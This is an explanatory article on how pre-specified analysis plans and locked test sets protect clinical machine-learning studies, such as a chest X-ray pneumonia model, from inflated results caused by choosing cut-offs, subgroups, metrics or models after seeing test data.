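# Pre-specification and locked test sets in clinical machine-learning studies

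## What a clinical machine-learning study measures, and what can be fixed in advance

A clinical machine-learning study tests how well a computer model, built from the records or images of past patients, detects a disease or predicts its course. The result is usually a few numbers, which hospitals, regulators and other researchers rely on when deciding whether the model should be used in care. These numbers depend both on the model and on the investigators' decisions, such as which patients to include and what to call disease. Investigators who make such a decision after seeing results, in a way that improves the reported performance, are doing post hoc optimisation, often without noticing it.

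Two practices guard against this. Pre-specification means fixing the question, data, metric, success criterion and analysis in a dated document before anyone can see the results. A locked test set is a group of patients whose data the developers cannot access until the model and the analysis are final.

### From X-ray archive to published number

Suppose a hospital group wants a model that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays. The investigators pull 20,000 X-rays from the archive, one for each adult who came to an emergency department with cough or fever. Each X-ray needs a label, pneumonia or no pneumonia, and the method used to assign it is called the reference standard. The investigators could accept the radiologist's routine report, which is cheap, or have a panel of doctors review each patient's blood tests, CT scan and later course, which is slower but better. They use routine reports for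 most of the X-rays and pay for a panel to review 1,000 patients.

Those 1,000 are the test set, which the team will use only to estimate the finished model's performance. Another 17,000 are training data, from which the software learns the model's parameters, the numerical weights that turn an image into a score between 0 and 1. The remaining 2,000 are tuning data. The team trains a dozen versions of the model with different settings and keeps the one that does best on these patients. Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, divided 700,555 public chest X-rays similarly, with 85% for training, 10% for tuning and 5% for testing.

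The winning version's score on the tuning data will be a little too good, because the team picked the winner on that score and part of its lead was luck. The team therefore needs to test it on patients whose data played no part in the choice. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) classifies data by how they are used, so a subset that developers consult to decide when to stop training is development data, whatever they call it. They usually call it a "validation set", which is confusing in medicine, where validation means testing. *Detection of pneumonia in children through chest radiographs using artificial intelligence*, for instance, describes 624 X-rays as an "internal test (validation) set", and a reader cannot tell from the label alone whether they were used to choose the model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) avoids the word for tuning data in its *Marketing Submission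 Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

Each test patient now gets a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as pneumonia. That cut-off is the operating point. With an operating point of 0.5, suppose the test patients divide like this:

| | Pneumonia by the reference standard | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 160 | 80 | 240 |
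| Model negative | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model clears, here 720 of 800, or 90%. A doctor looking at a positive result will want the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct, here 160 of 240, or 67%. It depends on how common pneumonia is among the patients. If only 50 of the 1,000 had pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 40 true positives and 95 false positives, and the predictive value would drop to 30%. The overall share of correct answers, 88% in the table, is a poor summary because a model that cleared everyone would reach 80%.

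Moving the operating point reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At a cut-off of 0.3, the model might catch 180 of the 200 patients with the condition but raise 200 false alarms instead of 80. Sensitivity would rise to 90% and specificity would fall to 75%. The AUC (area under the curve, also called the c statistic) does not depend on a chosen cut-off. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test set contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.90 means that the model orders 144,000 of them correctly. A high AUC does not show how many patients the model will miss at the cut-off a hospital uses.

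An AUC measured on the training patients can be nearly useless. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fitted a simple model of death after injury to samples from a trial of 20,207 patients. The AUC was 0.815 with all the data, but it ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 when they fitted the model to small samples and measured the AUC on those same patients.

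All these figures measure agreement with the reference standard, so a weak standard can make a model look better than it is. Hofmeister's group got an AUC of 0.985 on their internal test set, where the labels came from routine radiology reports. The same model got 0.738 and 0.735 on 430 patients from two other cohorts, where an expert panel decided who had pneumonia. Hofmeister and colleagues attribute the drop to the earlier labels. They are probably largely right, but the labels cannot explain all of it because the patients also differed (one cohort consisted entirely of hospital patients over 65).

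### Stored data, new patients, and care

The invented study measures accuracy on stored X-rays and diagnoses, which makes it quick and cheap. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) also used stored data, comparing a commercial system with an emergency physician on 920 patients. The patients had come to the hospital between March 2025 and February 2026, and the ethics committee approved the study in July 2026. The design has two weaknesses. Only patients who had also had a CT scan could enter, and three quarters of them had at least one of the abnormalities under study, far more than a general X-ray clinic would see. And when the outcomes are already in a database, outsiders have to trust that nobody looked at them beforehand.

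In a prospective accuracy study, the investigators fix the analysis before they enrol patients. They run a locked model, one whose weights, preprocessing and cut-off are all frozen, on each new X-ray and compare its output with the reference standard once that is known. Because the diagnoses have not been made when the analysis is fixed, they cannot influence it. Such studies take time, so investigators may be tempted to keep them small. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before the current trial, the team tested its software on 1,092 stored X-rays but tried one of the models on only 30 cases in real time, too few to estimate any of the figures above precisely. Hofmeister's study is partly prospective. Its patients had joined two earlier prospective studies, which compared chest X-rays with CT scans,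 but the model read their X-rays years later.

A randomised trial measures what happens to care when the model is switched on. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, randomised days at five English hospital trusts, so that on some days software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue and on others it did not. Across 93,326 X-rays, prioritisation cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis hardly differed (44 days against 46). An accuracy study could not have shown this, because the main delay was elsewhere in the hospital. Radiologists had the software in both groups, so the trial tested the effect of reordering the queue, not whether AI helps radiologists read X-rays.

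A trial can also take accuracy as its outcome. In da Silva and colleagues' trial, Brazilian cities start without the software and adopt it in random order, and the trial compares how accurately general practitioners read X-rays with and without its help. The investigators commit to not changing the weights or cut-offs once recruitment begins.

### The choices

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, list the decisions that define a prediction study, including the choice of outcome, data filtering and metric, and point out that the results can influence any decision not made beforehand. The choices for the pneumonia study might look like this.

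| Choice | Before the results | After the results |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | All adults with cough or fever at five hospitals | The three hospitals where the model did well |
| Exclusions | No blurred images, by a written rule | No portable X-rays, once most errors turn out to be on them |
| Outcome definition | "Possible pneumonia" counts as pneumonia | Whichever reading of "possible" gives the better figure |
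| Metric | Sensitivity and specificity | AUC, because sensitivity disappointed |
| Operating point | 0.5, from the tuning data | The cut-off that works best on the test set |
| Subgroups | Patients over 65 | The best of twenty groups |
| Model version | The winner on the tuning data | The winner on the test set |

Most entries in the right-hand column would seem reasonable in a published paper. Portable X-rays are harder to read, for example, and AUC is a standard metric. So a reader often cannot tell which column a choice came from.

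Published studies show how much discretion researchers have. Damar and Yaman excluded 155 of 1,075 patients, 19 of them because the software's output was missing or had failed. In a hospital, the software would miss any pneumonia in a patient whose reading failed, so there is a case for counting those patients. Damar and Yaman could not choose the software's cut-off, because the manufacturer had fixed it beforehand.

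The definition of disease leaves the most latitude. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested the same product as Damar and Yaman, at practically the same cut-off, on 940 patients in Turkey and Bulgaria. Damar and Yaman had counted whatever the CT report described, while Basar and colleagues counted an abnormality only if a radiologist could reasonably see it on the X-ray as well. Sensitivity for lung nodules and masses was 63% in Damar and Yaman's study and 77% in Basar and colleagues'; for fluid in the lungs it was 58% and 74%. For collapsed lung it was about 90% in both. The patients also differed, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. But both definitions are defensible, and an investigator free to choose after seeing the results could pick the one that gave higher sensitivity.

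How a study classifies "possible" cases can change its result. Readers in one of Hofmeister's cohorts graded pneumonia on a four-point scale. In the main analysis, the team counted "possible" as no pneumonia, and the model and the radiologists did not differ significantly. The team also reported an analysis with "possible" counted as pneumonia, in which the radiologists did significantly worse than the model.

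All of this can happen without bad faith. Jessica Hullman, one of Hofman's co-authors, writes in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that people mostly just try harder for the things they are invested in.

### What the plan does and what the locked test set does

Pre-specification and held-out test sets come from different fields. Medicine contributed pre-specification through registration, which means depositing the study plan in a public, time-stamped registry. *Registering transparency*, a history of the World Health Organization's registry platform, traces the case for registries to publication bias, the habit of leaving disappointing trials unpublished. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public in 2000, according to *Clinical trial registration was associated with lower risk of bias*. In 2004 leading medical journals announced that they would reject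 trials that investigators had not registered by the start of enrolment. *Tackling Publication Bias and Selective Reporting in Health Informatics Research*, an editorial published that September, called this step overdue after almost twenty years of demands. Holding out data is an older idea, which *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) credits to a psychologist, Larson, in 1931. Machine learning later built its benchmarks and competitions on held-out data, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

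With a pre-specified plan, analysts can't change the patients, the metric or the cut-off to suit the results without the change showing. Developers also can't adjust the model to the patients in a locked test set, because they haven't seen those patients' data.

In the pneumonia study with a locked test set and no plan, an independent statistician holds the data on the 1,000 patients, the developers hand over a frozen model, and the statistician runs it once. Sensitivity is 80%, and the team had hoped for 90%. But the model caught 92 of the 100 pneumonia patients who had a fever and only 68 of the 100 who did not, so the paper leads with "92% sensitivity in febrile patients". Every count is correct and no developer saw a test image, but the team found the 92% figure by searching through the results for a high one. Hofman and colleagues warn that this kind of selection can happen earlier,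 during training and tuning. In their social media example, which holds the data and the kind of model fixed, the model was almost 100% accurate at predicting whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, largely because few posts do, but it explained about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts. A researcher who tries both questions on the tuning data and takes only the easy one to the test set will get an accurate result, but will have chosen the question because the model did well on it.

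Suppose the team now has a plan, but the test set is on a shared drive. The plan names sensitivity at a cut-off of 0.5 in all adults as the primary endpoint, the one result on which the study's success will be judged, and sets the target at 85%. The first run gives 80%. An engineer sees that most of the missed cases are portable X-rays, adds more of those to the training data and tries again, getting 83% and then 86%. The paper reports the planned metric at the planned cut-off in the planned patients, but this is no longer a test on unseen patients, because the engineer used the model's errors on the test set to decide how to retrain it.

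Reusing the test data after a disappointing result is easy to do. Hofman's team watched six doctoral students in machine learning work through a prediction task under a written plan, then asked what they would do if the test result were lower than expected. Three described steps that meant going back to the test data. Six students' answers to a hypothetical question cannot establish how common the habit is, but these students had just spent a session on the reasons to avoid it. A plan can forbid a second run, but as Hullman says of plans in general, "it's still an honor system". Withholding the test data from the developers removes the need to trust them not to run the test again.

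Some statisticians think the drawbacks of a locked test set outweigh its benefits in small studies. Collins and colleagues advise against splitting a modest dataset at random, because the split leaves too few patients for both training and testing, and because researchers can repeat it until they like the result. Collins and colleagues prefer bootstrapping, which refits the model on many resampled copies of the full dataset, estimates how much testing the model on the patients used to build it overstates its performance, and subtracts that amount. This advice is reasonable for a dataset of a few hundred patients. However, bootstrapping corrects only for the modelling steps that the analyst repeats in each copy, and these don't include choosing a metric or outcome definition by looking at the data. It also leaves all the data with the developers. Developers can build the model on all the data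 they have and still test it independently if they collect the test patients separately. FDA recommends something close to this, with test data that are independent of the training and tuning data and generally come from several other sites.

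## How choosing after seeing the results inflates performance

A test set is a sample of patients, so a model's score on it differs from its true performance by chance. When investigators make every choice before seeing the results, the score is about as likely to be too high as too low. But if they try several options on the test set and publish the best score, that score is too high on average, because the best-scoring option tends to have benefited from chance. The size of the error depends mainly on how many patients are in the test set and how the investigators searched among the options.

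### Picking the best of several models

Suppose a model classifies 80% of all patients correctly. Its score on a random test set of n patients will vary around 80% with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which for 200 patients is 2.8 percentage points. If the team tests this one model once, the score is right on average.

Now suppose the team tests 20 models, all truly 80% accurate and with unrelated errors, and reports the best. The scores roughly follow a bell curve around 80%, and the highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the center. With a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, the best model therefore scores about 80 + 1.87 × 2.8, or 85%, but it is still only 80% accurate on new patients.

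The same arithmetic applies to sensitivity, which the invented pneumonia study measures on its 200 test patients with pneumonia. The study's plan set a target of 85%. A model that truly catches 80% of cases would reach that target about 4% of the time, but a team that tried 20 such models would have at least one reach it more than half the time.

The table shows the average inflation, in percentage points, for the best of several equally good models.

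| Models tried | 200 patients | 2,000 patients | 20,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Testing on more patients reduces the inflation considerably, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Comparing more models increases it less than one might expect, with a rise from 20 to 100 models adding less than two points even on the smallest test set.

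Real models differ in accuracy, so picking the highest scorer tends to find a better one. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 models vary around 80% with a standard deviation of one point. On 200 patients, the winner will score about 5.6 points above 80%, but only 0.6 points of that are real and 5.0 are luck, so the choice depends mostly on chance. On 2,000 patients, the winner will score about 2.5 points above 80%, and more than half of that is real. Choosing on a large test set is therefore a sensible way to find a good model, although the winning score still overstates the model's accuracy.

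The figures in the table also apply only to models that make unrelated mistakes. Twenty versions of one network, all trained on the same X-rays, will mostly fail on the same patients. An unusually easy batch of patients raises all 20 scores together, so only the luck particular to each version affects which one scores highest. If ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the 5.3 points become 3.7, and at 0.9 they become 1.7.

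In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured this similarity for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent, which is a correlation of about 0.6. With models this similar, the best score among 20 models tested on 200 patients would still be about 3.3 points too high.

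### Letting earlier results guide later models

So far the team could have listed all 20 models before testing any of them, which makes it fairly easy to guarantee that none of the scores is far off. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management*, give the standard formula. For all k models to score within ε of their true accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ, the test set needs ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²) patients. With a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, that is 738 patients for one model and 1,337 for 20. Twenty times as many models need less than twice as many patients because k appears only inside a logarithm. With n patients fixed, the possible error grows roughly as √(log k / n).

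The guarantee no longer holds once the result of one test influences the next model. This is called adaptive reuse, and the engineer did it by retraining the pneumonia model between test runs.

On 200 test patients, a model can get anywhere from 0 to 200 right, so its score has 201 possible values. By the time the team builds its twentieth model, it has seen one of 201¹⁹ possible sequences of 19 scores, which is more than 10⁴³. Each sequence could have led to a different twentieth model. Because the test patients helped determine which model the team built, a guarantee has to cover every model it might have built. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* puts this count into the formula for a fixed list. With n patients and k models built in turn, the number of possible models is at most (n + 1)ᵏ. The logarithm of that is k × log(n + 1), so k is no longer inside the logarithm, and the error bound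 becomes about √(k/n), apart from a slowly growing factor. Drawing a fresh test set for every model would restore the original guarantee, but by Hubis and colleagues' formula it would take about 26,700 patients for 20 models.

Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* that this upper bound is nearly attainable, using an attack that a contestant could run against a competition's leaderboard. In a version of this attack, the labels of 1,000 test patients are coin flips, so no model can be right about new patients more than half the time.

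1. Generate 400 predictors that also guess at random, and score each of them on the test set.
2. Wherever a predictor scores below 50%, reverse all its answers. Every predictor now scores at least 50%, and the average is 51.3%.
3. For each patient, let the 400 predictors vote and take the majority answer.

On average, 205 of the 400 votes for a patient are now correct. The number of correct votes varies by about 10 from patient to patient, so the majority is right for about 69% of the test patients. On new patients the majority is right 50% of the time, because the predictors contain no information about anyone outside the test set.

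If the team had only picked the best of the 400 predictors, it would have reported about 55%. Both methods require the same 400 scores, but the vote combines a little information from every score, while picking the best predictor uses only the largest. The vote's result depends on the ratio of predictors to patients, so 80 predictors are enough to reach 69% on a test set of 200 patients.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the predictors that score below 50% instead of reversing them. They ran it on 12,000 coin-flip labels and used 4,000 of them to calculate the leaderboard score. That score rose well above chance, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%.

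Some ordinary ways of building models can inflate performance much as voting among random guesses does. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows this with another simulation, in which an analyst has 10,000 measurements on each subject, none of them related to the outcome. The analyst looks for measurements that correlate with the outcome in the training data, checks each correlation on the test set, and keeps the measurements whose correlation has the same sign in both. A simple classifier built from the 500 with the strongest correlations then scores over 63% on that test set, although its true accuracy is 50%.

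The test set had 10,000 subjects, which would be large for medicine. It failed because the analyst had already used it to check each of the 10,000 measurements before using it to score the classifier. This might well have felt like extra care to the analyst, since each measurement had to pass two checks. Dwork and colleagues note that neither cross-validation nor bootstrapping solves the problem. They propose their own method, Thresholdout, which limits what each query reveals.

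### Cut-offs, subgroups and metrics

Even when the model is frozen, investigators can still make other choices after seeing the results. The best-studied example is the choice of cut-off. Investigators often pick the cut-off that maximises the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), then report sensitivity and specificity at that cut-off in the same patients.

Suppose the scores of patients with and without the disease form two bell curves whose centres lie two standard deviations apart. The best cut-off is halfway between them, where sensitivity and specificity are both 84%. A small sample follows these curves only roughly, so lowering the cut-off slightly might catch two more patients with the disease without adding any false positives, just because no patient without the disease happened to score in that gap. Choosing the cut-off with the highest Youden index in the sample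 favours cut-offs that benefit from such chance gaps.

*Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) simulated studies that picked the cut-off from their own data. When true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, studies of 40 patients reported about 90% for both, and studies of 200 reported about 86%. The team also examined five systematic reviews that included both studies of this kind and studies that had fixed the cut-off beforehand. The diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number, was on average 1.71 times as high in the studies that picked the cut-off from their data (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.82). That is roughly the difference between 84% and 87% on both measures. The two groups of studies may have differed in other ways, but the difference is in the direction the simulation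 predicts.

The two-point inflation from searching over cut-offs on 200 patients is smaller than the five-point inflation from choosing among 20 unrelated models, even though the search can involve far more than 20 candidates. It is smaller because neighbouring cut-offs classify nearly all patients alike, so the chance errors in their measured performance are highly correlated.

Data from real patients give similar results. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled 100 studies of a depression questionnaire and treated the 44,503 participants as a whole population. They drew 1,000 simulated studies of each of four sizes from this population and chose the best cut-off in each study. The table shows how much the simulated studies overstated sensitivity, on average, at the chosen cut-offs.

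| Participants per study | Overstatement of sensitivity (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 |

Specificity stayed within one percentage point of its true value. Only about 10% of the participants had major depression, so a study of 100 people measured sensitivity on about ten of them and specificity on about 90. For the same reason, a large total sample does little to prevent inflated estimates of a model's sensitivity when the disease is rare. Levis and colleagues also cite a review of 172 accuracy studies of depression questionnaires, where the median study had 194 participants and about 20 cases. A study of that size that chose its own cut-off would overstate sensitivity by about five percentage points.

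In that review, 76% of the studies found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those, the researchers recommended theirs for their own population. According to an abstract by the same group in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers* (2020), researchers sometimes defend such a cut-off by arguing that their kind of patient needs a different one. They could be right, but chance alone produces large differences. In an earlier resampling study of a postnatal depression scale, which Levis and colleagues summarise, the best cut-off ranged from 5 to 17 in samples of 100 people from the same pool, and from 8 to 13 in samples of 1,000.

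Choosing a subgroup can inflate a result much more than choosing a cut-off, because each subgroup is smaller than the whole test set. Suppose the 200 pneumonia patients come from ten hospitals, 20 from each, and the model truly catches 80% of cases at every hospital. The hospital with the best result will show a sensitivity of about 93% on average. The gain is larger than it would be if the hospitals had patients in common, because their chance errors are independent.

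Switching metrics after seeing the results gives a team extra chances to report a success. The team isn't simply picking the larger number, since sensitivity and AUC are on different scales. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one at a fixed cut-off, and a statistical test has a 5% chance of showing a false improvement on each metric. A team free to report either sensitivity or specificity has two chances of a false success. These are independent, because sensitivity is calculated from patients with the disease and specificity from those without it, so the overall risk is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. Adding AUC as a third option raises the risk further, but by less, because AUC uses the same patients.

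These choices also combine, so three metrics, two definitions of pneumonia and four rules for excluding images make 24 possible analyses. Many of these overlap heavily, so choosing the best result inflates performance less than it would with 24 unrelated analyses. But the investigators may feel that they made only three decisions, each for a decent reason.

### Why heavily used benchmarks held up

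Researchers have published thousands of machine-learning papers with scores on the same few public test sets, often after extensive tuning. If the worst case were typical, this reuse would have made those benchmarks unreliable years ago. By the late 2010s, several groups wanted to know how much of the reported progress was real.

Researchers have tested old models on new data. Mania and colleagues recount that Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Yadav and Bottou tested models for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, on digits that its creators had left out of the standard test set and that hardly anyone had used since.

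According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, all the models did substantially worse on the new data. Most of the drop probably came from small differences between the old and new images, rather than from inflated scores on the old test sets. The newer models had had more time to adapt to those test sets, so they should have lost the most if inflation had caused the drop, but they didn't. The better a model had done on the old test set, the better it did on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 the best models lost the least.

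Rebuilding a test set always leaves some doubt of this kind, since nobody can copy the original procedure exactly. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoided most of this doubt by studying 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predictions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, used for a running score, and a private part, used for the final ranking. In most competitions the split is random, so a large gap between a model's two scores would suggest that contestants had adapted to the public part. Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of this, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions, and the effect among the top submissions was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. They concluded that the results "cast doubt on the standard narrative" about test-set reuse, and questioned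 whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable.

Mania and colleagues attribute the durability of benchmarks partly to the similarity of the models. Worst-case analysis assumes that researchers might submit any set of predictions. In practice they submit variations on a few designs, which mostly succeed and fail on the same images, so there are far fewer distinct attempts than submissions. The size of the test set also matters. ImageNet researchers usually test on 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculate that, with a test set of this size, the standard bound allows 257,397 models listed in advance to be tested with every score within one percentage point of its true value, at 95% confidence. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold.

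Blum and Hardt had suggested another reason. Researchers often care only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, and ignore the exact score if it doesn't. If each improvement must be at least one percentage point, there can be at most about 100 between 0% and 100%, so most submissions reveal very little about the test set. The majority-vote attack depends on the small differences that these researchers ignore. Mania and colleagues think these explanations work together, which seems right, since neither rules out the other.

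More recent work has not settled how far this reassurance extends. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) repeats that overfitting was not the main problem with standard benchmarks, but bases this on the 2019 studies. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) warns that contestants can easily overfit public leaderboards and shows the competitions with the largest gaps between public and private scores. It chose those competitions for their gaps, so they do not contradict Roelofs and colleagues' finding about competitions in general. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes a case closer in scale to medical studies. By 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting. This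 acknowledgement is not a measurement of overfitting, but 100 scores per task is far outside the range where any guarantee holds.

### Test sets of tens or hundreds of patients

Clinical test sets are often hundreds of times smaller than ImageNet's. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points on 50,000 images and 2.8 points on 200 patients. The best-scoring of 1,000 equally good, unrelated models would, by chance, score about 0.6 points above its true accuracy on the images and about 9 points above it on the patients. Research habits that did no visible harm on ImageNet could therefore produce a misleading clinical paper.

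In their study of Kaggle competitions, Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive reuse. Among the competitions scored by accuracy, five had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. Three of these had test sets of 300 to 500 examples, a fourth had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people, and the fifth had a faulty split. Roelofs and colleagues did not count the five as examples of adaptive overfitting, partly because small test sets produce large gaps by chance. That was reasonable for a study of typical competitions, but clinical studies look much more like these outliers. The seven-person test set also shows that counting scans instead of patients can make a test set seem larger than it is.

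Medical competitions provide some direct evidence. In one, contestants used CT scans to predict whether a throat tumour was linked to human papillomavirus (HPV). They saw their AUC on the public part of the test set throughout, but learned nothing about the private part until the contest ended (*Matched computed tomography segmentation and demographic data for oropharyngeal cancer radiomics challenges*). According to *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology*, the team in first place on the public part had an AUC of 1.0 there but came last on the private part, with an AUC of 0.52.

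*Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* describes a competition that had a public test set of 198 patients and showed scores to five digits. One contestant worked out every patient's diagnosis from the scores alone and shared the method, which several others used to get perfect scores. They did this deliberately, and a hospital team would have no reason to, but it shows how much a few hundred precise scores can reveal about a small test set. Public scores also predicted the final ranking poorly. Two of the ten best models on the final test set had done worse than random guessing on the public one.

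Striking cases like these are more likely to be written up. *Machine learning for medical imaging* covers a broader sample of eight medical-imaging competitions on Kaggle. The shift in models' scores between the public and private parts of the test data was often larger than the winner's lead over a model at the edge of the top 10%. Someone who chose among the leading models by their public scores would often have been choosing by luck.

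Similarity between models should still help in medicine, perhaps more than on ImageNet, because a hospital team usually tries variations of a single network. At a correlation of 0.9, the best of 20 models tested on 200 patients scores only 1.7 points too high. But similarity doesn't reduce the inflation from choosing a subgroup, because each subgroup has its own patients. It also gives little protection when a team looks at individual errors and retrains to fix them, as the engineer with the portable X-rays did, because the team learns far more from each test than a single score.

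In the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 studies, the models' accuracy fell but their ranking stayed the same. The ranking is enough for researchers comparing methods, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on a pneumonia model needs an accurate estimate of its sensitivity to know how many cases it will miss.

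## Writing the plan: target condition, metric, success criterion and sample size

A written plan prevents post hoc optimisation only if it is specific. A plan that says only "We will assess the model's diagnostic accuracy" rules out none of the choices the pneumonia team could make after seeing its results. One way to check a draft is to ask whether two statisticians, working independently from the plan and the finished data, would have to calculate the same results.

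Suppose the pneumonia team has retrained its model and wants to test it on new patients. The table shows a vague version of each entry next to one that would pass this check.

| Entry | Vague | Leaves no choice open |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and patients | Detect pneumonia in patients with suspected infection | Flag X-rays for a doctor to read within the hour; all adults arriving with cough or fever at five named hospitals from 1 March |
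| Reference standard | Expert diagnosis | Majority vote of three doctors who see blood tests, CT scan and 30-day course but not the model's output; "possible" counts as pneumonia |
| Primary endpoint | Performance of the model | Pneumonia or no pneumonia, per patient, from the first X-ray of the visit |
| Metric | Standard accuracy measures | Sensitivity and specificity, each with a 95% confidence interval by a named method |
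| Operating point | The optimal cut-off | 0.4, the highest cut-off with at least 90% sensitivity on the tuning data |
| Success criterion | High sensitivity and specificity | Lower confidence limit above 80% for sensitivity and above 85% for specificity |
| Comparator | Radiologists | The duty radiologist's first report on the same X-rays, as a secondary comparison |
| Unreadable images, missing outcomes | Unusable cases excluded | An unreadable image counts as an error by the model; patients without a panel diagnosis stay out of the main analysis and count as errors in a second one |
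| Subgroups | Explored as appropriate | Over-65s and portable X-rays, reported with intervals and no claim of success |
| Several tests | Corrected where necessary | Both primary criteria must be met; no other result can make the study a success |
| Sample size | All available patients | Enrol until 226 patients have pneumonia, about 1,130 in all |

### Patients, diagnosis and cut-off

The intended use comes first because most of the other entries depend on it. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a triage test, which is used to decide who gets further tests. A triage test with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 30% could be very useful, because it would miss one in 1,000 people with the disease and spare 30% of those without it further testing. The same test would be useless as a final diagnosis, because it would wrongly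 label 70% of people without the disease as having it.

The model's intended use also determines which patients belong in the study. A criterion of "suspected infection" lets the team decide later who was suspected, whereas cough and fever are symptoms that staff record on arrival, before anyone runs the model.

The plan has to specify who makes the reference-standard diagnosis, what information they can see, how they resolve disagreements and what happens to doubtful cases. Doctors who know the model's output may lean towards it, which makes the model look more accurate. AEYE Health's *Pivotal Prospective Clinical Trial to Demonstrate the Efficacy and Safety of AEYE-DS* (2021), the protocol for testing software that looks for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes), defines the target condition exactly. A patient has the condition if expert readers grade the retina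 at level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or find swelling at its centre. If the two eyes differ, the worse one counts.

The software in that trial can work from one photograph of each eye or from two, and the company planned to test both. The protocol also bases the primary endpoint on the one-photograph version, so the company can't choose its primary result after seeing which version does better.

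A plan that lists AUC, sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy still needs to identify one as the primary metric. The choice depends on what the software does. For software that points out possible abnormalities to radiologists, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends a measure such as AUC as part of the primary analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary endpoints. AUC, which summarizes performance across all cut-offs, is reasonable there because each radiologist decides how cautious to be. It suits the pneumonia model less well because the hospital will use a single cut-off.

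The plan can state the operating point as a number or, if the model is unfinished, as a rule for deriving the number from the tuning data. Korevaar and colleagues suggest first setting the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity, then looking for a cut-off that satisfies both. This is a good way to use tuning data, but on the test set it would bring back the inflation that Leeflang and colleagues measured. According to *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review, papers on diagnostic AI frequently omit how the researchers selected the threshold, so readers often can't tell whether it came from the tuning data or the test set.

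### What counts as success

The pneumonia team's first plan set a target of 85% sensitivity, which could mean two things. If only the estimate has to reach 85%, a model that truly catches 82% of cases will pass about one time in six when tested on 200 pneumonia patients. Under a stricter reading, the study succeeds only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 85%. These intervals are calculated so that, over many studies, 95% of them contain the true value.

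This second reading is superiority to a fixed goal. The study tries to reject the null hypothesis that the true value is no better than the goal. If the null hypothesis is true, the lower limit of a 95% interval will be above the goal at most 2.5% of the time, which is the one-sided error. Suppose the model correctly identifies 200 of 226 patients with pneumonia, or 88.5%. The interval runs from about 84% to 92%, so the study succeeds against a goal of 80% but fails against a goal of 85%.

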